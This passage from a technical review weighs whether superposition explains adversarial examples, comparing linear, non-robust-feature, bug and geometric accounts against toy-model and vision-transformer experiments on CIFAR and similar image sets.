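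They tested this on logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, which they trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the test images, and 99% after they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read such digits easily. This model has a single weight vector, so there is no second direction that could overlap with it. Adversarial examples can therefore occur without superposition.

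The worst-case derivation above uses overlaps between features where Goodfellow and colleagues use the model's weights. In Goodfellow's account, the sensitivity comes from weights that the model needs for its task, so it would remain even if every feature had its own dimension, whereas sensitivity caused by superposition should disappear. Stevinson and colleagues treat their account as a refinement of that one, in which linearity makes gradient attacks possible and the arrangement of the features determines which directions are sensitive.

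The linear explanation also has problems in deep networks. Many networks divide the input space into a large number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its attacked version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This is evidence against the linear explanation as a full account of deep networks, and equally against any version of the superposition argument in which the effects of small pixel changes add up linearly through the whole network. The logistic regression result is unaffected, since that model's score is linear everywhere.

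### Brittle patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input x. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if this average is still positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. In their account, the vulnerability comes from features that are useful but not robustly useful. People may not notice these patterns, but training rewards a network for using them because they help predict the labels of ordinary images, and an attacker can then reverse them.

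In their main experiment, they used PGD to change each training image slightly until an ordinary network misclassified it, for example classifying a dog as a cat. They then labelled that image "cat", although a person would still see a dog. Finally, they trained a new network on these relabelled images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new network scored 63.3% when the researchers chose the false classes at random. In a harder version, they gave all images of one class the same false label, so a network that learned to rely on what was visible in the pictures would classify real images wrongly. The new network still scored 43.7%. The small perturbations must therefore have carried information about the false class that also holds for real images of that class.

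They also built a training set that kept only the patterns used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under an attack that reduced a normal network's accuracy to zero. Changing the data alone made the network more robust, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out superposition, because data with fewer useful patterns also give the network fewer features to store.

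The two explanations differ more clearly on the role of network width. If brittle patterns cause the vulnerability, a network wide enough to hold every feature will still learn them because they improve its predictions. Stevinson and colleagues hold instead that the same feature could be robust if the network represents it in a direction orthogonal to those that affect the decision, and brittle if its direction interferes with them.

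Later work questions what the brittle patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attack that looks like noise may be changing something meaningful.

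### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Some adversarial examples are bugs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that it had to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starts, still gave the correct answer. These attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard PGD. On a newly trained network, only 0.8% had the intended effect, compared with 52.1% for PGD. In a repeat of the harder mislabelling experiment, a network trained on these attacks reached 2.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD attacks.

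Nakkiran also produced vulnerability in a task with no brittle patterns. Each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier for this task can tolerate changes of 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it fitted nearly all of the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels caused the vulnerability. The task has only one property worth representing, so a shortage of dimensions is an unlikely explanation unless each memorised image counts as a feature.

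Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed brittle patterns were the only cause. As long as such patterns exist, fixing bugs will not get rid of adversarial examples.

To study how common each type is, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and checked the effect on four others that differed only in their random initialization. They measured how far each attack moved the average output of the four, relative to the normal difference between images of the two classes. A value near zero indicates a bug in the attacked network.

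| Largest change per pixel | Share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Bugs therefore make up most of the weakest attacks but almost none of those at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. At 1/255 it reduced the share of bugs to 27.8%, but manipulating the patterns that all the networks used still took the same size of change. Adversarial training made the required change about four times larger.

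Interference could cause either kind of weakness. If a network places unrelated features together arbitrarily, attacks that exploit the overlaps should work only on that network and look like bugs. If the data determine which features overlap, the same attack should work on all five networks, and Crawford and colleagues would attribute it to brittle patterns. Their measurement separates shared weaknesses from individual ones, but it can't show whether a shared weakness comes directly from the data or from how networks compress the data.

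### High-dimensional geometry

Other explanations rely on the geometry of high-dimensional space rather than on what the network has learned. In such a space, almost every point can lie close to the edge of a region that contains only a small share of the points.

If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of all inputs are within about 0.04 of an error, while two random inputs are typically 1.4 apart. This is true whatever the classifier's width or training, and even when the errors all lie together in one round cap, the arrangement that makes them hardest to reach.

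Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Ilyas and colleagues also object that geometric arguments like this cannot fully explain what happens in practice, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets. The geometry may limit how robust a classifier can become, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces classifiers so much less robust than adversarial training does.

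### Six phenomena that superposition might explain

Gorton and Lewis list six facts about adversarial examples and suggest that superposition can explain all of them. The table compares their explanations with rival ones, except for transfer between networks, where the superposition explanation comes from Stevinson and colleagues.

| Phenomenon | Explanation from superposition | Rival explanation | Does the rival do as well? |
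|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | Attacks combine many small changes to overlapping features | Small changes add up in any linear model | Yes |
| Perturbations look like noise | The changed features have nothing to do with the target | The best attack follows the signs of many weights | Yes |
| Attacks transfer between networks | Similar data lead to similar overlaps | Networks learn the same brittle patterns or similar weights | Yes |
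| Adversarial training is costly and reduces accuracy | Less superposition means fewer features | The network gives up brittle but predictive patterns | Yes |
| Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret | Each neuron can represent one thing | The network drops patterns that people can't recognise | Partly |
| Training on mislabelled attacked images works | Attacks contain combinations of useful circuits | Attacks contain real patterns of the false class | Yes, and more directly |

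The logistic regression model accounts for the first two rows by itself. The best attack on it follows the sign of each weight, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the resulting image is not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s. An attack can therefore look like noise without involving any unrelated features.

Both rival explanations have direct evidence about transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their mislabelled images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images, as one would expect if the networks shared brittle patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier. When an attack on the deep network fooled both, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when a much less linear model replaced the linear classifier. Similar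 overlaps between features could also produce such agreement, so transfer alone does not support one account over the others.

The extra compute that adversarial training needs is compatible with any explanation, but the loss of accuracy is more useful for telling the explanations apart. If superposition is the cause, a sufficiently wide network could become robust without losing accuracy, since it would not have to drop any features. If robustness instead means giving up predictive patterns, extra width should not eliminate the loss entirely.

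The row on interpretability gives the best support for superposition as an explanation. Ilyas and colleagues prove, for a simple problem with two normally distributed classes, that robust training can bring the model's gradient closer to the line between the class averages. This result helps to explain why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people, but not why individual neurons should come to represent single concepts, which less superposition would make possible.

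The mislabelling experiment is the hardest of the six to explain by superposition. A new network can learn from the perturbations only if they contain patterns that are useful to it as well. Perturbations that exploited arbitrary overlaps in the first network would not, so Gorton and Lewis have to assume that the interfering circuits are useful and that other networks share them. This assumption brings their explanation close to the one Ilyas and colleagues designed the experiment to test.

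Brittle patterns also explain every row at least partly, so superposition is not the only explanation that needs just one cause. Experiments that vary a layer's width are a better test, because brittle patterns and high-dimensional geometry give no reason to expect vulnerability to fall as the features get more dimensions. But narrowing a layer also limits the rank of its weight matrix, and Stevinson and colleagues cite work that attributes the vulnerability of low-rank networks to a few directions that the weights stretch far more than the rest. Stevinson and colleagues respond that two layers of equal rank can have quite different overlaps between features, and so be vulnerable to different attacks. An experiment that separates interference from low rank would therefore also have to check whether the particular overlaps predict which attacks succeed.

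## Experiments on small synthetic networks

In a small synthetic network, researchers can choose the features instead of estimating them, as they must in a trained image classifier or language model. They generate inputs from the chosen features, send them through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and read every overlap between features directly from the weights. They can also vary the amount of superposition and test whether adversarial vulnerability changes with it.

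### The first attack experiment

The networks of Elhage and colleagues take a list x of n feature activations, compress it into m dimensions and try to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so the entry of WᵀW in row j and column i is the overlap of features j and i. On each input, a feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

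Without superposition, the row of WᵀW for a stored feature contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Superposition replaces the zeros with small positive and negative numbers, each of which an attacker can use to change that feature's readout.

The researchers controlled superposition by varying S. When every feature is always active, superposition doesn't benefit the network, but the network stores more features as they become rarer. They measured this by summing the squares of all the entries of W and dividing by m. A stored feature has a direction of length about one and an ignored feature has a direction of length about zero, so this gives the number of stored features per dimension.

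They first generated attacks by following the gradient. On very sparse inputs, however, the ReLU outputs zero about 99% of the time, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction for an attack. They therefore calculated the attacks directly. The input change that moves the readout of feature i the most is proportional to row i of WᵀW. They calculated this change for every feature, scaled each change to 10% of the average input length, and used the one that did the most damage.

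Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. The worst-case formula derived earlier predicts this. An attack of length ε shifts a readout by about ε√(n/m), where n is the number of stored features, so the squared error it causes is proportional to n/m. The formula ignores the bias and the ReLU, but the experiment shows that they do not protect a trained network from the effect. More training data might not help either, since superposition is the best solution for sparse data even with unlimited examples.

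### Thirty levels of sparsity

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, in which the probability that a feature is active ranged from 1 down to 0.1. With the 2022 attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. (Their formula for features per dimension divides by the number of features instead of the number of dimensions. This is probably a slip in notation, since they use the same letter for both.)

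Gorton and Lewis used a different attack for their main results. The 2022 attack does the most damage to one output, but another change of the same size may cause a larger total error across all 100. They added a little noise to the input to avoid the zero gradients, then took one step along the gradient of the total error. They again limited the attack to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability still rose with superposition, except for a striking dip where the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

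Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but the analysis by Elhage and colleagues suggests a reason. When one feature of a pair is active, the other's readout is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero, and a small change to the input can't raise it above zero. Positive overlaps, which appear once the network packs features more tightly, don't have this protection. Whatever its cause, the dip shows that vulnerability doesn't depend only on the number of features per dimension, even in a network this simple.

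Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the superposition, so each network is attacked on a different kind of input. They argue that this should work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to pass through. The size of the attacks supports their argument, since the average input length falls from about 5.8 to about 1.8 as sparsity increases over the range they test. This shrinks the attacker's budget from about 0.58 to 0.18, yet vulnerability rises.

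It seems unlikely that the sparser networks are more vulnerable simply because they store more features for an attack to target. If all the directions were orthogonal, an attack of length ε could change the output by at most ε, however many features the network stored.

The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Gorton and Lewis express vulnerability relative to the network whose features are always active. That network also has only 20 dimensions for 100 features, and it avoids superposition by keeping only 20 combinations of them. It therefore differs from the other networks both in how much it can reconstruct and in how much its features interfere. A network with 100 dimensions, trained on the same sparse data, would have been a cleaner comparison.

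### Adversarial training in the same networks

If superposition makes these networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly, using the calculated attack on a randomly chosen feature. Superposition fell, but they had to use attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks adversarially for 150,000 steps, on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary networks and were less vulnerable to attack. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between different features was about half as high with adversarial training as without it. An attacked input activated many interfering features at once in the ordinary network, but in the adversarially trained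 one it activated about as few as a clean input did.

This comparison avoids the problem with sparsity because both networks learn from the same distribution of features. Its weakness is that adversarial training can change more than a network's level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so some of the improvement must come from something else. They conjecture that it comes from the pattern of overlaps between features.

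They describe the result as evidence that robustness controls superposition. The claim at issue is that superposition causes vulnerability, but a training method that lowers both does not by itself show which one causes the other. The relationship also does not always hold in other networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training can increase a network's estimated number of features while making it more robust.

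### Which features does adversarial training drop?

A network can reduce its average overlap by rearranging its features or by storing fewer of them. If the average covers all 100 features, dropping about 30 would halve it even if the other 70 did not move, because only about half of the pairs would remain.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training makes networks drop features, particularly the brittle ones that Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust. The first experiment used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, at four values of S between 0.78 and 0.90. The adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one at all four values. Elimadi chose this range because the effect was consistent there. In the sparsest cases, with S at 0.98 and above, both networks kept every feature.

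In the second experiment, Elimadi labelled 30 features robust and 70 non-robust before training. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity. Without it, the network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities.

The result is very clean, but the experiment's design makes it hard to interpret. Elimadi made the robust features strong by multiplying them by 6.0 and the non-robust ones weak by multiplying them by 0.2. Because the loss is a squared error, a strong feature counts 900 times as much as a weak one. At S = 0.90, leaving out all 70 weak features adds about 0.25 to the squared error of an average input, whereas leaving out a single strong feature adds about 32 whenever it is active. Any pressure to store fewer features would therefore make the network drop the weak ones first.

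The attacks were also very large compared with the weak features. Elimadi set the limit at 10% of the average input length, or about 0.9 to 1.35 in these data. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase one or create a false one with a fraction of the allowed perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues defined brittleness by how a feature predicts the label, but the synthetic data have no labels, and "non-robust" here means little more than "small".

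The first experiment suggests that brittleness isn't needed to explain why the network drops features. All 100 features had the same strength and frequency, so none was more brittle than another before training, and the network still dropped some of them. A simpler explanation that fits both experiments is that storing fewer features reduces the interference an attacker can exploit, and the network drops the features whose removal hurts its performance least. It can do this without removing superposition completely. After dropping the 70 weak features, Elimadi's network still had 30 features in 20 dimensions.

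Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept. As written, the calculation cannot show this, because it uses the 20 × 20 matrix WWᵀ, which compares the hidden units. Comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. The text describes sums over features, so the error may be only in the formula. Even with the correct matrix, there would be a problem with how Elimadi rescaled the directions before comparing them. A feature counted as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01, and rescaling makes such a direction look as important as any other, although the network hardly uses it.

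### A classification task with a known answer

Reconstruction is an unusual task, and an attack on it has no wrong class to aim for. Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which they can calculate the true class of any input, including an attacked one. The input contains several numbers for each of n classes, which serve as evidence for that class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network first compresses the input into m dimensions and then calculates a score for each class:

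h = W_e x, z = W_d h

The network has no ReLU and classifies more than 95% of inputs correctly. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true class. In most experiments, researchers simply assume that a small change to the input doesn't alter the true class.

The best attack follows from the two weight matrices. Let w_c be the row of W_d that produces the score for class c. If the true class is s and the attacker wants the network to answer t, the attacker has to raise

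z_t − z_s = (w_t − w_s)ᵀW_e x

A perturbation δ adds (w_t − w_s)ᵀW_e δ to this difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest increase for a given length of δ comes from

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the direction that encodes the evidence for each class c is nearly the same as w_c. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). If all the directions are orthogonal, this change is zero for every class except s and t. If they overlap, the attacker can also use classes unrelated to the mistake.

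Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in a plane. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class 3 has (1, −1)/√2. Suppose that the evidence is 0.3 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and nothing for class 3, and that an attacker with a budget of 0.2 wants the network to answer class 1. The formula gives these changes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
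| Evidence before the attack | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Change | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Network's score before | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.21 |
| Network's score after | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 1. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, although class 3 is neither the true class nor the attacker's target. Adding evidence for class 3 raises the score of class 1 and lowers the score of class 2 because of how the directions overlap.

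If the direction of class 3 were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the best attack on the same pair would not affect class 3. The two arrangements have the same rank but different best attacks.

The formula also shows that overlap does not always create a vulnerability. Take three classes whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The score of class 1 is a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃, which is 1.5 times the difference between a₁ and the average evidence for all three classes. The other two scores follow the same pattern, so the class with the most evidence always has the largest score. No attack on this network can succeed, even though the three features interfere. Superposition can create adversarial examples, but whether it does depends on how the features are arranged and what the next layer has to compute from them.

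### Do real attacks follow the formula?

Stevinson and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD and measured the cosine similarity between the successful perturbations and the predicted ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine with the predicted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

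Random directions scored about 0. The two larger networks gave the same figures after the researchers added a bias and a ReLU to the output. Attacks that don't use gradients also pointed roughly in the predicted direction. One method, which estimates the gradient by trying small changes, reached cosines of 0.86 with 30 classes and 0.79 with 90. A random search reached 0.55 with 90 classes.

These cosines mainly confirm that PGD works. The formula gives the steepest direction in any linear network, with or without superposition, and PGD follows that direction. A close match would be just as likely in a network with orthogonal classes, where the attacks would fail.

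In a further test, the researchers trained networks in which one class had to stay orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes left the evidence for the orthogonal class unchanged. So removing a single feature's overlap removed that feature from the attack, even though the rest of the network stayed in superposition.

### Giving every class its own dimension

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned orthogonal directions, and the researchers found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. This is partly true by definition, because orthogonal directions of equal length make the scores proportional to the evidence, so any attack that changes the answer also changes the true class. The experiment also showed that training finds this arrangement when the layer has enough dimensions.

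Stevinson and colleagues then varied the number of classes at two widths and measured how often the network was still right after an attack of length 0.2:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

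Accuracy after an attack is below 100% in the first row, even though no attack succeeded at that ratio. This measure can also count as errors the inputs that the network got wrong before the attack.

The researchers conclude from the trend down each column of the table that superposition drives the vulnerability. But the number of classes also increases down each column, which makes the task harder and gives the true class more competitors. Comparing the two columns at a similar number of classes avoids this problem. Accuracy under attack is 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, although the second task is slightly harder. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the table because the two networks differ mainly in how many dimensions they have for their features.

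At the same number of classes per dimension, the wider network is more robust in every row except the first, so the ratio n/m alone does not explain the results here either. Eight evenly spaced directions in a plane are 45 degrees apart, so neighbouring classes get similar scores and a small perturbation can swap their order. Twenty directions in five dimensions can be spaced farther apart.

### Correlated data and transfer

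Many attacks on one network also fool another. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks have exactly the same best attacks if one's directions are a rotation or reflection of the other's. If Q is the rotation, the second network has the weights QW_e and Qw_c, and its best attack is

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. A rotation changes every individual weight but none of the overlaps, so only the overlaps matter for transfer.

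Networks that start from different random weights will have similar overlaps only if the data pushes them toward the same arrangement. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data and compared all 45 pairs of networks within each kind. In the first kind, the evidence for each class was independent. In the second, classes came in pairs that became active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to be active together, which ties every class to all the others.

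| Data | Similarity of overlaps between networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circular | 0.92 | 98% |

The figures are for networks with two dimensions, and the similarity is the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps. In networks with 30 dimensions and 90 classes, the similarities were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute the transfer of adversarial examples to brittle patterns that different networks learn from the same data. The synthetic task has no such patterns, since the evidence defines the correct answer, so similar feature overlaps in different networks can cause transfer on their own. The experiment doesn't show that they are the usual cause, because both may contribute when networks are trained on real images.

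As with sparsity, changing the correlations also changes the inputs under attack. In the circular data, evidence for neighbouring classes often appears together, so more inputs may have nearly equal evidence for two classes. A small perturbation would make any network misclassify such inputs. Attacking the same set of inputs in all three groups of networks would show how much of the increase comes from the change in inputs.

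### Vulnerability with room to spare

These tasks leave an attacker little to exploit apart from interference. In the classification task, the network only has to add up evidence and compare the totals. A successful attack therefore has to exploit a difference between the network's scores and the real totals, which comes mainly from compression. The task also rules out the effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described, in which many small changes to the input add up, because here changes that add up in the evidence also change the true class. This design is well suited to showing that interference can cause adversarial examples, but it can't show how much interference matters in a network with other weaknesses.

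A different synthetic task shows that networks can be vulnerable to attack without any shortage of dimensions. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated d-dimensional data in n clusters with orthogonal centres of length √d, and assigned each cluster to a positive or negative class. The network has one hidden layer with enough neurons to give each cluster its own, and a network with a separate neuron for each cluster would resist any attack up to a length of order √d.

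Gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't find that solution. Li and colleagues prove that every positive neuron ends up pointing toward the average of all the positive centres, and every negative neuron toward the average of the negative ones. The network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but an attacker can fool it by subtracting a little of every positive centre and adding a little of every negative one, because these changes add up in the same neurons. An attack of order √(d/n) is enough, which is a factor of √n shorter than the other solution would require.

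The proof assumes an input dimension d at least of the order of n¹⁰, but the same averaging appeared in an experiment with 10 clusters, 3,072 input dimensions and 10 neurons. When the researchers instead trained a network to identify the cluster and derived the class from its output, each neuron learned a single cluster centre. The resulting classifier provably resists attacks of order √d. The data had the same orthogonal clusters, so the original weakness can't be explained by a lack of room to represent them separately, and arose because the coarse class labels didn't require the network to do so.

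The arithmetic closely resembles that of an attack on superposition, because many small changes combine in one readout. But the averaged network has merged its features so completely that no decoder could recover them from the hidden layer. It doesn't meet Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires the features to be recoverable. Adding dimensions would not fix the weakness, because the network already had dimensions it didn't use.

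## Image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer

Unlike the synthetic networks, an image classifier takes pixels as input, and nobody has a full list of its features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore treated the classes as the features and forced them to share a layer too small for them.

They used vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They trained these on four standard image sets: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), STL-10 (10), CIFAR-100 (100) and TinyImageNet (200). They inserted a layer just before the classifier, with a width m between 0.2 and 1.0 times the number of classes, so on CIFAR-10 it had between two and ten dimensions. They repeated the training from five random seeds.

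### Two profiles of an attack

The classifier computes the score of class c as z_c = w_c·h, where h is the activation vector of the narrow layer and w_c is the class's vector. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the pixels of an image of class s, and the network now answers t. Two lists of numbers, with one entry per class, describe the attack:

- The input-space profile measures how far δ pushes the pixels in the direction that raises each class's score: p_c = ∇ₓz_c·δ.
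- The latent-space profile is what the overlaps predict: q_c = w_c·(w_t − w_s). This is the formula for the best attack on the synthetic networks.

The correlation between the two lists is 1 if the attack pushes every class in exact proportion to the predicted amount.

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an attack that changes a classifier's output from "truck" to "car". The formula also predicts how the attack affects the other eight classes. If the vector for "ship" were closer to "car" than to "truck", the perturbation should also push the pixels toward "ship", even though the attack doesn't target that class.

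The correlation fell from 0.89 in the narrowest layer to 0.16 in the widest on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100. The researchers replicated the experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with a quite different design. Networks trained from different seeds again arranged the classes in similar ways.

Ordinary classifiers don't have such a narrow layer, so the researchers also tested a version without one. When they increased the weight decay, the effective dimension of the representation (roughly, the number of directions it uses) fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This is the most interesting result because training produced the compression, rather than the researchers building it in.

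### How much of the correlation is linear algebra

The two profiles are less independent than they look. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, ∇ₓz_c = Jᵀw_c, so

p_c = (Jᵀw_c)·δ = w_c·(Jδ) ≈ w_c·Δh

where Δh is the change that the attack causes in h. Both profiles therefore multiply the same class vectors by something, Δh in one case and w_t − w_s in the other. If those two vectors point the same way, the correlation is 1 whatever the overlaps are, and even if there are none.

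Because the attack changed the answer from s to t, it must have raised z_t − z_s, so Δh·(w_t − w_s) is positive and the angle between Δh and w_t − w_s is below 90 degrees. In a plane, that restricts Δh to half of the possible directions.

The size of this effect can be estimated if the class vectors are evenly spread and sum to zero, because the correlation across all classes then equals the cosine of the angle between Δh and w_t − w_s. If Δh is random except that it points to the correct side, the average cosine is 2/π, or about 0.64, in two dimensions and about √(2/(πm)) in m dimensions. In a replication of the synthetic experiments with six classes and two dimensions, random perturbations that succeeded also had an average cosine of 0.64 with the PGD attack.

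| Network | Dimensions | Measured correlation | Random shift to the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, narrowest layer | 2 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, widest layer | 10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, narrowest layer | 20 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, widest layer | 100 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| No narrow layer, low weight decay | 29 (effective) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| No narrow layer, high weight decay | 6 (effective) | 0.79 | 0.34 |

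The last column is only a rough benchmark, because real class vectors form clusters. The highest correlation, 0.89, is the least surprising of the high ones, because a random shift would produce most of it. The correlations of 0.61 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 under high weight decay are much further above their benchmarks. Part of the decline with width would occur even if the attacks had no relation to the predicted direction beyond succeeding.

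The measurement still tests mainly whether the attack moves h straight from one class toward the other. In a deep network it might not, because the earlier layers can make h much easier to move in some directions than in others. A small gradient step is proportional to Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), so it moves h along JJᵀ(w_t − w_s). If the pixels can move h equally easily in every direction, this is parallel to w_t − w_s and the correlation is 1 at any width. If a pixel change of a given size moves h twice as far in the easiest direction as in the hardest, the cosine between the two vectors can't fall below 0.8. If it moves h ten times as far, the cosine can fall to about 0.2. A high correlation therefore shows that the earlier layers don't distort the attack much. A low correlation in a wide layer may mean only that the earlier layers distort the attack, not that interference has gone away.

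The profile also means something different here than in the synthetic task, where the evidence for each class was a separate input and adding evidence for an unrelated class helped cause the mistake. In an image classifier, "ship" is an output whose score changes because h has moved. This change may be a by-product that doesn't help the attack succeed.

### Does the vulnerability disappear in a wide layer?

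The correlation describes the shape of successful attacks but doesn't measure how many attacks succeed. That number matters more in judging whether interference makes classifiers unreliable.

In an earlier series of experiments on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer, froze its weights, and replaced its classifier with a narrow linear layer followed by a new classifier. They varied the width of the narrow layer but kept the same frozen layers before it. They then attacked each network using PGD with different limits on how much each pixel value could change. The middle columns give the share of correctly classified images that the network still got right under attack.

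| Width | Clean accuracy | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.1 | Attacks that transferred (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduces the vulnerability but does not remove it. Under the weak attack, the failure rate falls from about 38% to 18%. At a limit of 0.05, the network with a dimension for every class still fails on about 90% of the images it had classified correctly, and at 0.1 it fails on practically all of them. An experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, showed the same trends, with robustness falling slightly faster as the attacks grew stronger.

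The networks seem to classify more images correctly when the attack limits the total length of the perturbation. Even with a limit of 5, they got between 30% and 43% of the images right. But PGD took 100 steps of length 0.01, so it couldn't move further than 1 from its starting point, and these figures probably overstate the robustness at the larger limits.

The difference between widths is also hard to attribute to interference alone, because the narrow networks are worse classifiers. In the later series too, the narrowest transformer had a clean accuracy of only 58.7% on CIFAR-10. The researchers divided by clean accuracy, which corrects for images the network got wrong but not for those it only just got right, and a poor classifier is likely to have more of those. The same problem affects transfer, since an attack made for one network will more easily fool another that only just classified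 the images correctly. Comparing only images that both networks classified by the same margin would be fairer.

One observation suggests that the compression itself plays a role. The attacked images shifted the scores of the original transformer, which lacks the narrow layer, in a similar pattern, but those shifts didn't lead to mistakes. This test can't show whether the narrow layer made the perturbation harmful through interference between unrelated classes or by leaving less distance between all classes.

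The vulnerability that remains at width 10 doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis either. A wide final layer gives the ten classes enough room, but the frozen layers before it may still hold many more features than dimensions, and an attack could exploit interference there. The experiment controls overlap only in the final layer, and most of the vulnerability comes from elsewhere.

### Classifiers with well-separated classes

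Ordinary classifiers give even clearer evidence that the final layer is not the main problem. That layer usually has far more dimensions than there are classes, and long training leads to neural collapse, in which the images of each class gather around a single point and the class vectors spread as far apart as they can. With C classes, the inner product of any two class vectors is −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for a hundred.

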